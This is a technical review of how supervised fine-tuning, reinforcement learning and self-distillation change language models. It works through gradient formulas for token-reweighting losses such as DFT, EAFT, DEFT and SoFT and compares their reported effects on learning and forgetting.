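Self-distillation lets a model learn from a demonstration without copying its wording. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own answers without seeing the demonstration and is trained to match the predictions it makes when the demonstration is in its context. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with SFT on the demonstrations, and forgot much less.

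*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that uses feedback on the model's attempts in place of a demonstration. It compares SDPO with SFT on correct answers that the model wrote when given that feedback. The training task was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Method | Programming problems | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own informed answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
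| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

When trained on examples that came from the model, ordinary SFT did slightly better than GRPO, an RL method, on the task itself and 0.4 points worse on the other benchmarks. The paper presents this as evidence that SFT forgets more, which is true, but the two methods were close on both measures.

On-policy data aren't always enough, however. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the effect of training on the model's own text from the effect of the objective, and finds that SDPO specialises a model well but doesn't reliably preserve its earlier abilities. The formulas suggest a reason. When the student minimises cross-entropy against the teacher's distribution $Q$ at a position, the push on each token is $Q_v - p_v$. This push is nonzero wherever the informed teacher would phrase something differently, even if the phrasing doesn't affect success.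 In RL, the expected push is zero at positions where the phrasing doesn't affect success.

### Cancellation within a group of answers

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, attribute the difference partly to GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero within each group. Write $S_k$ for the gradient of answer $k$'s log-probability and $\bar S$ for the average over the group. Because the advantages $\alpha_k$ add up to zero,

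$$\sum_k \alpha_k S_k = \sum_k \alpha_k\left(S_k - \bar S\right)$$

GRPO neither strengthens nor weakens anything that all the answers have in common, such as the same opening phrase. SFT gives every example a weight of 1, so it strengthens whatever the examples share.

When the model samples answers from exactly its own distribution, $\bar S$ is already zero on average, and the cancellation only removes noise. The cancellation does more when the sampling distribution differs from the model's, as it did for Zhu and colleagues, who divided the logits by 0.6 before sampling, a common setting that favours likely tokens. In the five-token example, this raises A's share of the samples from 0.70 to 0.89. SFT on these samples would push A's logit up by 0.19 and the other four down, whether or not A led to better answers. Advantages that sum to zero remove that push.

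They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four kinds of task, either all mixed together or one after another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, tasks mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, tasks mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
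| RL, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Sequential SFT made the model worse at all four tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflict between tasks, but logic accuracy fell from 31% to 9% even though logic came last and no later training could have overwritten it. SFT on logic alone had raised accuracy to 35%, so the earlier stages must have left the model unable to benefit from the logic examples. The mixed run shows that an SFT gradient can improve all four tasks together.

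Their best evidence for conflict comes from an experiment in which they trained a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks, then added all four sets of weight changes to the original weights. The combined model kept 94% of the separate models' performance when the copies were trained with RL, but only 65% when they were trained with SFT.

The weight changes also differed in size, with an average length of 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for RL. But the SFT runs imitated reasoning written by other models, the two methods used different maths and code datasets, and the learning rate was 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000003 for RL. A threefold difference in learning rate is too small to produce a 250-fold difference in length alone, but the cancellation was only one of several differences between the runs. In *Sparse but Critical*, where both methods used the same amount of data and number of steps,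 SFT changed the weights only 2.4 times as much as RL in the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.9 times as much in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, measured relative to the size of the weights.

Zhu and colleagues also report that RL changed only about 20% of the weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found similarly sparse changes in their own RL runs and attribute them to rounding, because they stored weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to record very small changes. With 32-bit weights, RL performed identically and the changes were no longer sparse. This result concerns the weights, so it doesn't undermine the finding that RL changes few token distributions.

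### Clipping and learning rates

RL methods often limit how much a batch of answers can change each token's probability. In GRPO and DAPO, a token gets no further upward push from a batch once its probability has risen by a set fraction since the model wrote the answer. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 0.01 reaches that point at 0.012. SFT normally has no such limit, so repeated steps can keep raising the probability of an unlikely target token.

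The Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping limits of 20% and 28%. The stricter limit left more positions nearly unchanged, but produced larger divergences at the positions that changed most. Clipping therefore affects how broad RL's changes are, but it can't be the main reason they are sparse, because most positions stayed close to the base model under the looser limit too.

The strongest challenge to the data explanation comes from studies of learning rates. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that, with well-chosen settings, SFT achieves similar gains on new tasks with little or no forgetting. Severe forgetting appears once the learning rate passes a threshold, mostly on tasks that require writing, such as code, maths or answers that follow detailed instructions. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that low learning rates tend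 to preserve the base model's internal features and abilities.

This conflicts with *RL's Razor*, in which Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost old abilities as they gained new ones from SFT on chemistry questions. *Tune for Retention* repeated its own analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and found settings that largely avoided the loss. The two papers used different tasks, and they may also have tried different ranges of settings. The lowest SFT learning rate in the language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* was 0.00001, so those experiments could have missed runs with lower learning rates that forget less.

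The first-order formulas can't explain why a lower learning rate would help, because they predict that halving the rate and doubling the number of steps gives the same changes at the trained position and everywhere else. The benefit must come from the terms they omit, which grow with the square of the step size. Large steps can overshoot or alter the network so much that contexts it used to keep separate begin to affect each other. A sudden threshold for severe forgetting fits this explanation better than one based on a steady pull towards unfamiliar phrasing.

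A low learning rate can therefore prevent much of the damage even when the examples come from another model, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between SFT and RL. In an experiment in *RL's Razor*, a model controlling a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a can. RL preserved more of the model's earlier ability to open and close drawers than SFT did, even with SFT learning rates as low as 0.000001.

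## Which tokens push hardest, and what reweighting them does

Within an update, target tokens with low probability have much larger gradients than those with high probability. The upward push on a target token's logit is $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for that token. This push is 0.99 when the probability is 0.01 and 0.10 when it is 0.90. The length of the whole logit gradient scales in nearly the same way, so it is about ten times as large for the first token as for the second.

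The resulting changes in probability are quite different. The table gives changes in units of $\eta$ and assumes that the logits can move freely and that the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens. If one other token had all of the remaining probability, the values in the last two columns would double.

| Target's probability | Push on its logit | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
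|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.0098 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.081 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.148 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The targets at 0.01 and 0.90 gain almost the same probability, although the log-probability of the first rises 98 times as much. The likely target has little probability left to gain, and the unlikely one starts so low that it would need about 44 steps of size 0.1 to get from 0.01 to one third.

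The unlikely target can have a larger effect in other contexts, because those contexts respond to the pushes on the logits, regardless of how the probability changes at the trained position. Suppose half of the 0.99 push carries over to a context where the same token has a probability of 0.30. The token's probability rises by about 0.10$\eta$ there, ten times its rise at the trained position.

### When a confident model meets a different token

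*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines *confident conflicts* as cases where the model's entropy is low and so is the probability it gives the target token. For example, the model might give 0.98 to one token and 0.01 to the token in the training example. In the paper's illustration, the training example contains "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". The paper reports a large cluster of these conflicts in SFT data but not in text the model generated. This is expected, since a model that gives 0.98 to one token rarely samples another.

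A token that the model considers unlikely may be correct. For example, it may name someone who took office after pretraining, while the model still confidently predicts the predecessor. It may also be a mistake, or a harmless choice of words that the model wouldn't have made. The logit gradient doesn't distinguish these cases, so SFT corrects the model just as strongly whether an unlikely token is informative or wrong, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out.

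Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts damage a model because they produce much larger gradients than uncertain predictions do. For targets with the same probability, the difference is small: the logit gradient has a length of 1.39 in the example above, and 0.99 if the model is undecided and gives 0.01 to each of 100 tokens, including the target. The two cases differ much more in where the downward push goes. In the conflict, a push of 0.98 falls on the one token the model was sure of, while no competitor in the undecided case gets more than 0.01.

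To test whether these tokens cause forgetting, Diao and colleagues excluded tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and target probability from the loss. This nearly eliminated the drop on their general benchmarks, but the model also learned the new domain less well, so training on at least some of the conflicting tokens was useful.

### Multiplying the loss by the probability

A popular remedy is to give unlikely targets less weight. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arrive at this remedy in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Like *Diversity or Precision?*, they find that SFT is equivalent to a reinforcement-learning policy gradient in which the reward for matching the example is multiplied by $1/p_y$. This factor is 100 for a target with probability 0.01, and they blame it for excessive gradients, unstable training and poor generalisation.

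Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this weight with a one-line change that multiplies the loss at each position by the target's probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathrm{sg}(p_y)\,\log p_y$$

Here "sg", for stop-gradient, means that the program treats the multiplier as a constant when it differentiates. Without this, training on $-p_y \log p_y$ would lower the target's probability whenever it was below about 0.37.

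The push on the target becomes $p_y(1 - p_y)$, which is 0.0099 for a target with probability 0.01, 0.25 at 0.50 and 0.09 at 0.90. A target at 0.90 now gets about nine times the push of one at 0.01.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked maths problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
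| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

DFT also did better on programming. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SFT lowered the HumanEval score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. On factual questions, however, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT shrinks the updates a model needs to learn a fact it doesn't know.

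DFT clearly works in some settings, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that the $1/p_y$ weight cancels. A target with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, but the model would draw it only once in a hundred samples on average, so the push on its logit is still only 0.99. DFT therefore adds a preference for tokens that already have high probability rather than removing a hidden distortion from SFT, and its gains need another explanation.

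### One multiplier for the whole vocabulary

DFT multiplies every entry of the logit gradient at a position by the same weight. In the five-token example, that weight is 0.10 when C is the target.

| Token | Probability | SFT gradient | DFT gradient | Share of the downward push, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | +0.070 | 78% |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.015 | 17% |
| C | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.090 | – |
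| D | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.004 | 4% |
| E | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.001 | 1% |

The same holds for any weight $w$ on the loss, provided the program treats it as a constant. The gradient becomes $w(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y])$, so a good paraphrase of the target still gets the same share of the downward push. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* proves that a weight of zero or more can weaken, strengthen or switch off a position's push, but can't reverse it. In Xie and colleagues' terms, reweighting changes how strongly the model imitates the example and leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. Other methods change how the push is divided among the non-target tokens by giving some of them some probability in the target distribution.

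Reweighting does, however, change how much each position counts relative to the others. If one position pushes B up and another pushes it down, their multipliers can determine whether B rises or falls.

### Why DFT sharpens the distribution

DFT has the same gradient as the loss $1 - p_y$, as Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. Minimising this loss maximises the chance that the model samples the example's token. When a context repeats with different continuations, the loss is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the most frequent one.

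Take the earlier case in which A follows a context 60% of the time and C follows it 40% of the time, while the model gives them 0.70 and 0.10. On average, SFT moves both towards their frequencies. The average DFT push on token $v$ is

$$p_v\left(q_v - \sum_u q_u p_u\right)$$

where $q_v$ is the token's frequency. It *raises* A by 0.098$\eta$ and *lowers* C by 0.006$\eta$, although the model already overestimates A and underestimates C. With enough training, A gets all the probability.

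*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result, assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum before the weights are recalculated. In the paper's training runs, DFT reduced entropy much more sharply than SFT and moved the model furthest from the base in KL divergence. This is surprising because DFT is supposed to preserve the model's existing probabilities.

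DFT sharpens the distribution even when the model draws the targets itself. The average SFT push on every logit is then zero, but the average DFT push is $p_v(p_v - \sum_u p_u^2)$. In the five-token example, this raises A's logit by 0.123$\eta$ and lowers the other four. This fits a result from Wu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct answers it had written itself. Its average score was 24.0% with the ordinary loss and 35.4% with DFT. GRPO reached 32.0%.

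Sharpening probably accounts for much of DFT's advantage. Wu and colleagues sampled answers from the model's unadjusted probabilities, so a sharper model gains accuracy by picking unlikely tokens less often. An experiment in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* supports this. After ordinary SFT with LoRA, the researchers froze the model and trained small gates to strengthen, weaken or reverse each learned change, with lower entropy as the only objective. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average maths score was 15.4% after SFT, 32.3% after DFT and 37.8% with the gates. Training the gates on the ordinary SFT loss instead gave 16.2%. Lowering entropy can therefore produce a larger gain than DFT's without any further information about which tokens are right.

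If this explanation is correct, DFT should help less when a model is already sharp, and results across papers mostly match this prediction. With Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* reports 34.7% for DFT and 20.0% for SFT. With the post-trained Qwen3-4B, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.5% for DFT and 41.0% for SFT. However, the two papers used different benchmarks and training data, and the 3,000 long reasoning examples Liu and colleagues used may have contained more that was new to the model.

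One way to limit the sharpening is to calculate the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. In the example with A and C, the frozen weights are 0.70 and 0.10. Multiplying them by the frequencies and rescaling gives a fixed target of 0.91 for A and 0.09 for C, so C keeps some probability. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tested this change in *PriFT*. The share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts was 14.8 percentage points higher than with weights from the model being trained. They also found that, during DFT, tokens in held-out answers that were likely at the start moved close to certainty, while the least likely moved towards zero.

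### How much the model already knows

Li and colleagues place SFT and DFT in one family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

whose push on the target is $p_y^{\alpha}(1 - p_y)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary $-\log p_y$. With $\alpha = 1$ it has DFT's gradient. The push peaks at $p_y = \alpha/(1 + \alpha)$, so with $\alpha = 10$ a target at 0.91 gets the most, and one at 0.10 gets practically nothing.

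They compared losses on 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, and concluded that the best loss depends on how well the base model already predicts the training answers. The table shows three typical results, along with the average probability the base model gives the target tokens in each domain.

| Task and model | Average target probability | Before training | SFT | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
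| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

In the puzzles, the model has to read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, something it had hardly ever seen in pretraining.

In maths, most of the gain came from ignoring unlikely targets. Training with the ordinary loss but leaving out every target with a probability below 0.2 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2%, slightly more than $\alpha = 1$ did.

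The failure on the puzzles follows from the formula, because a target token with probability 0.01 gets only a hundredth of its usual push. The few tokens the model already predicts well, such as the formatting around an answer, then dominate the update. This may be a bigger problem than the small size of the updates, since AdamW largely compensates when all the gradients shrink together. The trained model's answers support this. Their similarity to the correct words scored 10, compared with 45 for the base model, so training made the model worse rather than leaving it unchanged.

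Two further comparisons vary the model and keep the domain fixed. The advantage of $\alpha = 1$ in maths increased as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In general instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with the ordinary loss and the 14-billion-parameter model did better with $\alpha = 1$. These results make it less likely that the pattern comes only from differences between maths, medicine and puzzles. Li and colleagues also prove that the ranking of the two losses reverses, but only for the first moment of training in a simplified model where predictions at the weak end are uniform over the vocabulary.

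Average probability is an imperfect guide, however. The post-trained Qwen models are strong at maths, yet DFT did worse than SFT on them. A high average also doesn't show whether the few unlikely tokens are mistakes or steps the model needs to learn.

### Weights that use the whole distribution

DFT weights each token using only the target's probability, so it doesn't distinguish a model that confidently prefers another token from one that is undecided. Two other schemes also account for how the model spreads its probability over the other tokens.

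Diao and colleagues' method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), weights the loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by $\log 20$ so that the largest possible weight is 1. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), which takes Li and colleagues' weight $p_y^{\alpha}$ and sets $\alpha$ at each position to the collision probability, $\sum_u p_u^2$. DEFT therefore behaves like SFT when the model is undecided and $\alpha$ is close to 0, and like DFT when the model is confident and $\alpha$ is close to 1.

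The table gives the push on the target's logit in three cases. In the first two, one token has a probability of 0.98, another has 0.01, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the last 0.01. In the third, 100 tokens have 0.01 each.

| Case | Target's probability | SFT | DFT | DEFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, example agrees | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| Confident, example disagrees | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
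| Undecided | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both schemes give a training token substantial weight when the model's probability is spread over several tokens, and very little when the model puts most of its probability on a different token. Neither weighting depends on whether the model or the example is right, so both schemes barely correct the model's confident errors.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 maths answers written by a larger model. They measured maths accuracy and the change in the average score on three general benchmarks.

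| Model | Maths: SFT | DFT | EAFT | General change: SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 63.5% | 69.3% | −4.6 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 66.5% | 55.3% | 65.5% | −3.2 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1% | 36.4% | 39.4% | −6.0 | −8.4 | −3.9 |

EAFT learned nearly as much maths as SFT and forgot less. But DFT, which gives confident conflicts even less weight than EAFT does, forgot more than SFT with two of the three models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. A possible explanation is that DFT keeps reinforcing the tokens on which the model and the example confidently agree, which EAFT leaves alone (first row of the previous table), and that this sharpening also causes forgetting.

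On base models, EAFT gives little of DFT's gain in maths. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wang and colleagues measured 16.8% for SFT, 32.1% for $\alpha = 1$, 15.8% for EAFT and 30.4% for DEFT. In medicine, DEFT had the best average with Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.0% compared with 50.2% for SFT, but with Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 39.9%, below SFT's 41.0%. Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.7% of the letter puzzles after EAFT, 43.0% after DEFT and only 0.8% after SFT. Li and colleagues got 35.2% from SFT with the same model and kind of puzzle, so the puzzle scores must depend heavily on the training settings and are weak evidence for any of these losses.

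Researchers also disagree about which end of the entropy range to leave out. Liu and colleagues do nearly the opposite of EAFT and drop the tokens with the highest entropy, along with those where the model has moved furthest from a reference model. With Qwen3-4B, their method raised accuracy only from 41.0% to 41.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 63.3% to 68.4%. The method also rewards entropy and penalises KL divergence directly on the dropped tokens, which may explain the extra variety better than the choice of tokens does.

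Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that methods like DFT suppress the very tokens that carry new behaviour. They derive the weight that best fits the writers' true distribution for a limited KL divergence from the base model:

$$w = p_y\left(\log\frac{p^*_y}{1 - p^*_y} - \log\frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}\right)$$

Here $p^*_y$ is the probability that a good writer would choose this token. The model can learn from the example if $p^*_y$ is higher than the model's own probability, but if it is lower, the example happens to contain a rare choice to which the model already gives too much probability. Telling missing knowledge from a bad label requires knowing $p^*_y$, which a dataset with one answer per prompt doesn't contain. Sabbaghi and colleagues replace $p^*_y$ with a constant, 0.93, and set negative weights to zero. Tokens of middling probability then get the most weight,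 and a target with probability 0.01 gets about 6% as much as one at 0.50, compared with 2% under DFT.

*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) also favours a middle range, but defines that range by the gap between the target's logit and its strongest competitor's. With only one competitor, the gap is 2.3 larger for a target with probability 0.999 than for one with probability 0.99, even though the two probabilities are almost the same.

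### Do easy tokens use up the training signal?

DFT is motivated by the concern that unlikely tokens have too much influence. The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that common words and stock phrases take up most of the gradient, leaving too little for the rare tokens on which correct reasoning depends. Shen and colleagues call this *gradient starvation* and state it as an inequality in which the average gradient for an easy token is much larger than for a hard one.

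If "easy" means that the model predicts the token well, then hard tokens, not easy ones, get the larger push on the logits. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Shen and colleagues also write that training drives the loss on easy tokens close to zero, which would make those tokens' gradients vanish.

The claim makes more sense for the total push across tokens. If $N$ tokens each have probability $p$, their pushes add up to $N(1 - p)$. Suppose an answer has 99 easy tokens for every hard one, and each hard token has probability 0.01.

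| Probability of the easy tokens | Total push from 99 easy tokens | Push from the hard token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

Easy tokens can outweigh hard ones early in training, but less so as the model learns to predict them. Their combined effect also depends on whether they move the network's weights in the same direction. If the 99 tokens at 0.90 pulled in unrelated directions, with gradients proportional to their pushes, their combined pull would be about $\sqrt{99} \times 0.1$, or 1.0, roughly equal to that of the single hard token.

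Part of the disagreement is about the word "easy", because common tokens aren't always predictable. A sentence can often continue with "the", "let" or a comma, and the model can't know which the writer chose. Wu and colleagues found that after DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly of this kind. Because such tokens are frequent and get large pushes, they could well take up much of an SFT update while teaching the model little about reasoning. But giving more weight to poorly predicted tokens, as *focal loss* does by multiplying the loss by a power of $1 - p_y$, would make those pushes even larger.

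Li and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only some of the tokens, chosen by the probability the base model gave them. In maths, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens gave far better results than ordinary SFT on all of them, and the least probable 10% accounted for most of the harm that ordinary SFT did. So the easy tokens weren't keeping the model from learning what it needed for maths. On the letter puzzles, where nearly every token was hard, the losses that gave unlikely tokens the most weight worked best.

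## Changing where the remaining probability goes

Weighting the loss doesn't change B's share of the downward push, even if B is a good paraphrase of the target C. A loss pushes B down less, or pushes it up, only if its target distribution gives B some probability.

### The target behind a loss

Any loss with logit gradient $g$ has an implied target, $Q = p - g$, as described earlier. Xie and colleagues write the targets of many SFT variants as a mixture,

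$$Q = \gamma\,\delta + (1 - \gamma)\,r$$

where $\delta$ is the one-hot target. The number $\gamma$ is how far the loss trusts the example's token, and $r$ is a distribution that shares out the rest. Plain SFT has $\gamma = 1$. Token-weighted losses set $\gamma$ to the weight and $r$ to the model's own current probabilities, so they add no information about the alternatives. For DFT, which weights the loss by the target's probability, Xie and colleagues derive a target of $2p_y - p_y^2$ for the example's token and $(1 - p_y)p_v$ for the others. With target C, that is 0.19 for C, 0.63 for A and 0.135 for B.

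An implied target describes only the next training step, although Xie and colleagues call the target more fundamental than the loss. $Q$ shows where training would end only if $Q$ stays fixed while the model changes. For example, halving the SFT loss gives C an implied target of 0.55, but that target rises with the model's probability, so training still takes C's probability towards 1. Doubling the loss gives A an implied target of −0.70, which isn't a valid probability.

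The table lists five targets for an example containing C that stay fixed. Here $p^0$ is the base model's distribution, $T$ is an invented teacher's distribution, and $u$ gives every token the same probability.

| Method | Target $Q$ | A | B | C | D | E | Effect on non-target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | – | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Plain SFT | $\delta$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pushes each one towards zero |
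| Label smoothing, $\lambda = 0.1$ | $(1-\lambda)\delta + \lambda u$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Makes them all equal, which raises E |
| Distillation | $T$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Moves each one to the teacher's value, which raises B |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | $(\delta + \lambda p^0)/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.117 | 0.025 | 0.850 | 0.007 | 0.002 | Shrinks them all by the same factor |
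| SoFT, floor 0.5 | $a\delta + (1-a)p^0$ | 0.389 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.022 | 0.006 | Shrinks them all by the same, milder factor |

Label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfidence, takes some of the target probability, here 10%, from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. An acceptable paraphrase therefore gets the same share as a nonsense token. In a vocabulary of 100,000, nearly all of the 10% goes to tokens that would spoil the answer. A model that matched this target at every position, and sampled without any adjustment, would write 100 tokens without any of these errors about 3 times in 100,000.

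The KL penalty adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p^0 \,\|\, p)$ to the SFT loss. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logits is $\lambda(p - p^0)$, which is zero at the start of training, so the first step is the same as a plain SFT step. The distribution that minimizes the combined loss gives the training token a probability of at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.83 for $\lambda = 0.2$, however low the token's probability under the base model.

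### A floor under the target token

In *SoFT*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a minimum probability $\tau$, which they call the floor, for the example's token. Their target is the distribution $Q$ that meets this floor and is closest to the base model's distribution $p^0$, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p^0)$. If the base model already gives the token more than $\tau$, the target is $p^0$. Otherwise, the token gets exactly $\tau$, and the other tokens' probabilities all shrink by the same factor.

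With target C and a floor of 0.5, the other four tokens have to fit into 0.50 instead of 0.90. Multiplying each by 0.50/0.90 gives 0.389 for A, 0.083 for B, 0.022 for D and 0.006 for E. The same distribution is a mixture of the one-hot target and the base model, with a weight on the one-hot target of

$$a = \frac{\tau - p^0_y}{1 - p^0_y} = \frac{0.5 - 0.1}{0.9} = 0.44$$

and the logit gradient therefore has two parts:

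$$p - Q = a\,(p - \delta) + (1 - a)\,(p - p^0)$$

At the start, $p = p^0$, so the second part is zero. The entries are +0.311 for A, +0.067 for B, −0.400 for C, +0.018 for D and +0.004 for E, each 0.44 times the plain SFT entry. The first step therefore goes in the same direction as a plain SFT step but is smaller, and it makes the competitors' probabilities more equal, as plain SFT does.

The second part grows as the model moves away from the base. With free logits and steps of size 0.1, the ratio of A to B falls from 4.7 to about 3.2 over the first 40 steps, while C rises to about 0.35. The ratio then rises to about 3.7 by step 100, with C at 0.47, and ends at 4.7. By that stage the update raises A slightly but still lowers B, D and E. Plain SFT has nothing to reverse the fall in the ratio, which is 1.5 after about 150 steps.

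If the example contains A instead, the base model's probability for A, 0.70, is already above the floor. SoFT then doesn't push that probability at the start and later holds it near 0.70, whereas plain SFT keeps raising it towards 1.

Developers choose what share of plain SFT's initial push to keep over a whole answer, and a program finds the floor that gives that share. For an answer with two positions, one with target C and one with target A, plain SFT's upward pushes are 0.90 and 0.30. A floor of 0.5 reduces them to 0.40 and zero, so SoFT keeps a third of the total. Jing and colleagues used validation data to pick shares between 0.15 and 0.80 for different subject areas, and code got the largest share in every setting.

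### Gains, drift and retained skills with SoFT

Jing and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 36,000 reasoning answers to maths, code, science and general questions, written by several other models. They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,252 records of agents serving customers, writing code, searching and using tools. Each score below is a geometric mean over four benchmarks. A task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The "new" benchmarks test the same kinds of skill with tasks from other sources.

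| Model | Familiar tasks: base | SFT | SoFT | New tasks: base | SFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2 | 43.6 | 48.1 | 85.7 | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.0 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 48.5 |

SoFT beat the base model on 22 of the 24 benchmarks, tied on one and lost slightly on another. For Qwen3-8B, though, about 70% of the overall improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the two customer-service benchmarks, where scores rose from 48.3 to 65.0 and from 20.7 to 48.3.

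Models trained with SoFT also stayed much closer to the base than those trained with plain SFT. On held-out answers, the KL divergence of the base model from the SoFT model was about a tenth of that for plain SFT. But staying closer to the base doesn't always preserve more of its skills. Among the 7B models, one trained with DFT moved far from the base but still solved most of what the base could solve. Another, trained with Rho-1, which uses only selected tokens, moved less but lost more of that ability.

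How much of SoFT's benefit comes from its target is hard to tell, because the models never got near it. For the 1.5B model, the targets would have closed 15 to 60% of the gap between the base model's probability for the example's token and 1, depending on the subject. At the start of held-out answers, the trained model had closed 7.2%. Plain SFT, whose target closes the whole gap, had closed roughly 21%. Each method had gone about a fifth of the way. (Held-out answers understate this somewhat, since no model can predict all of another writer's choices.)

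That early in training, the pull back towards the base model is still weak, and SoFT behaves much like SFT with small, well-chosen weights. Jing and colleagues define the obvious control, a loss with the same fixed weights $a$ and no pull towards the base, but they don't include it among the six methods they compare with SoFT. Their experiments therefore show that the full method works, but not whether the protected ratios are the reason.

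### Asking a teacher about the alternatives

The base model's opinion of B is only as good as the base model. A teacher can supply a better one, and TARGET-SFT, the method Xie and colleagues propose, uses a teacher mainly where the student finds the example's token unlikely:

$$Q = p_y\,\delta + (1 - p_y)\,r, \qquad r_v \propto p_v^{\,1-\eta}\; T_v^{\,\eta}$$

With the teacher from the table and $\eta = 0.5$, the target for an example containing C is 0.457 for A, 0.193 for B and 0.300 for C, with D and E almost unchanged. This target pushes B up, although the example doesn't contain it. DFT would give C a target of 0.19 at the same position and push B down.

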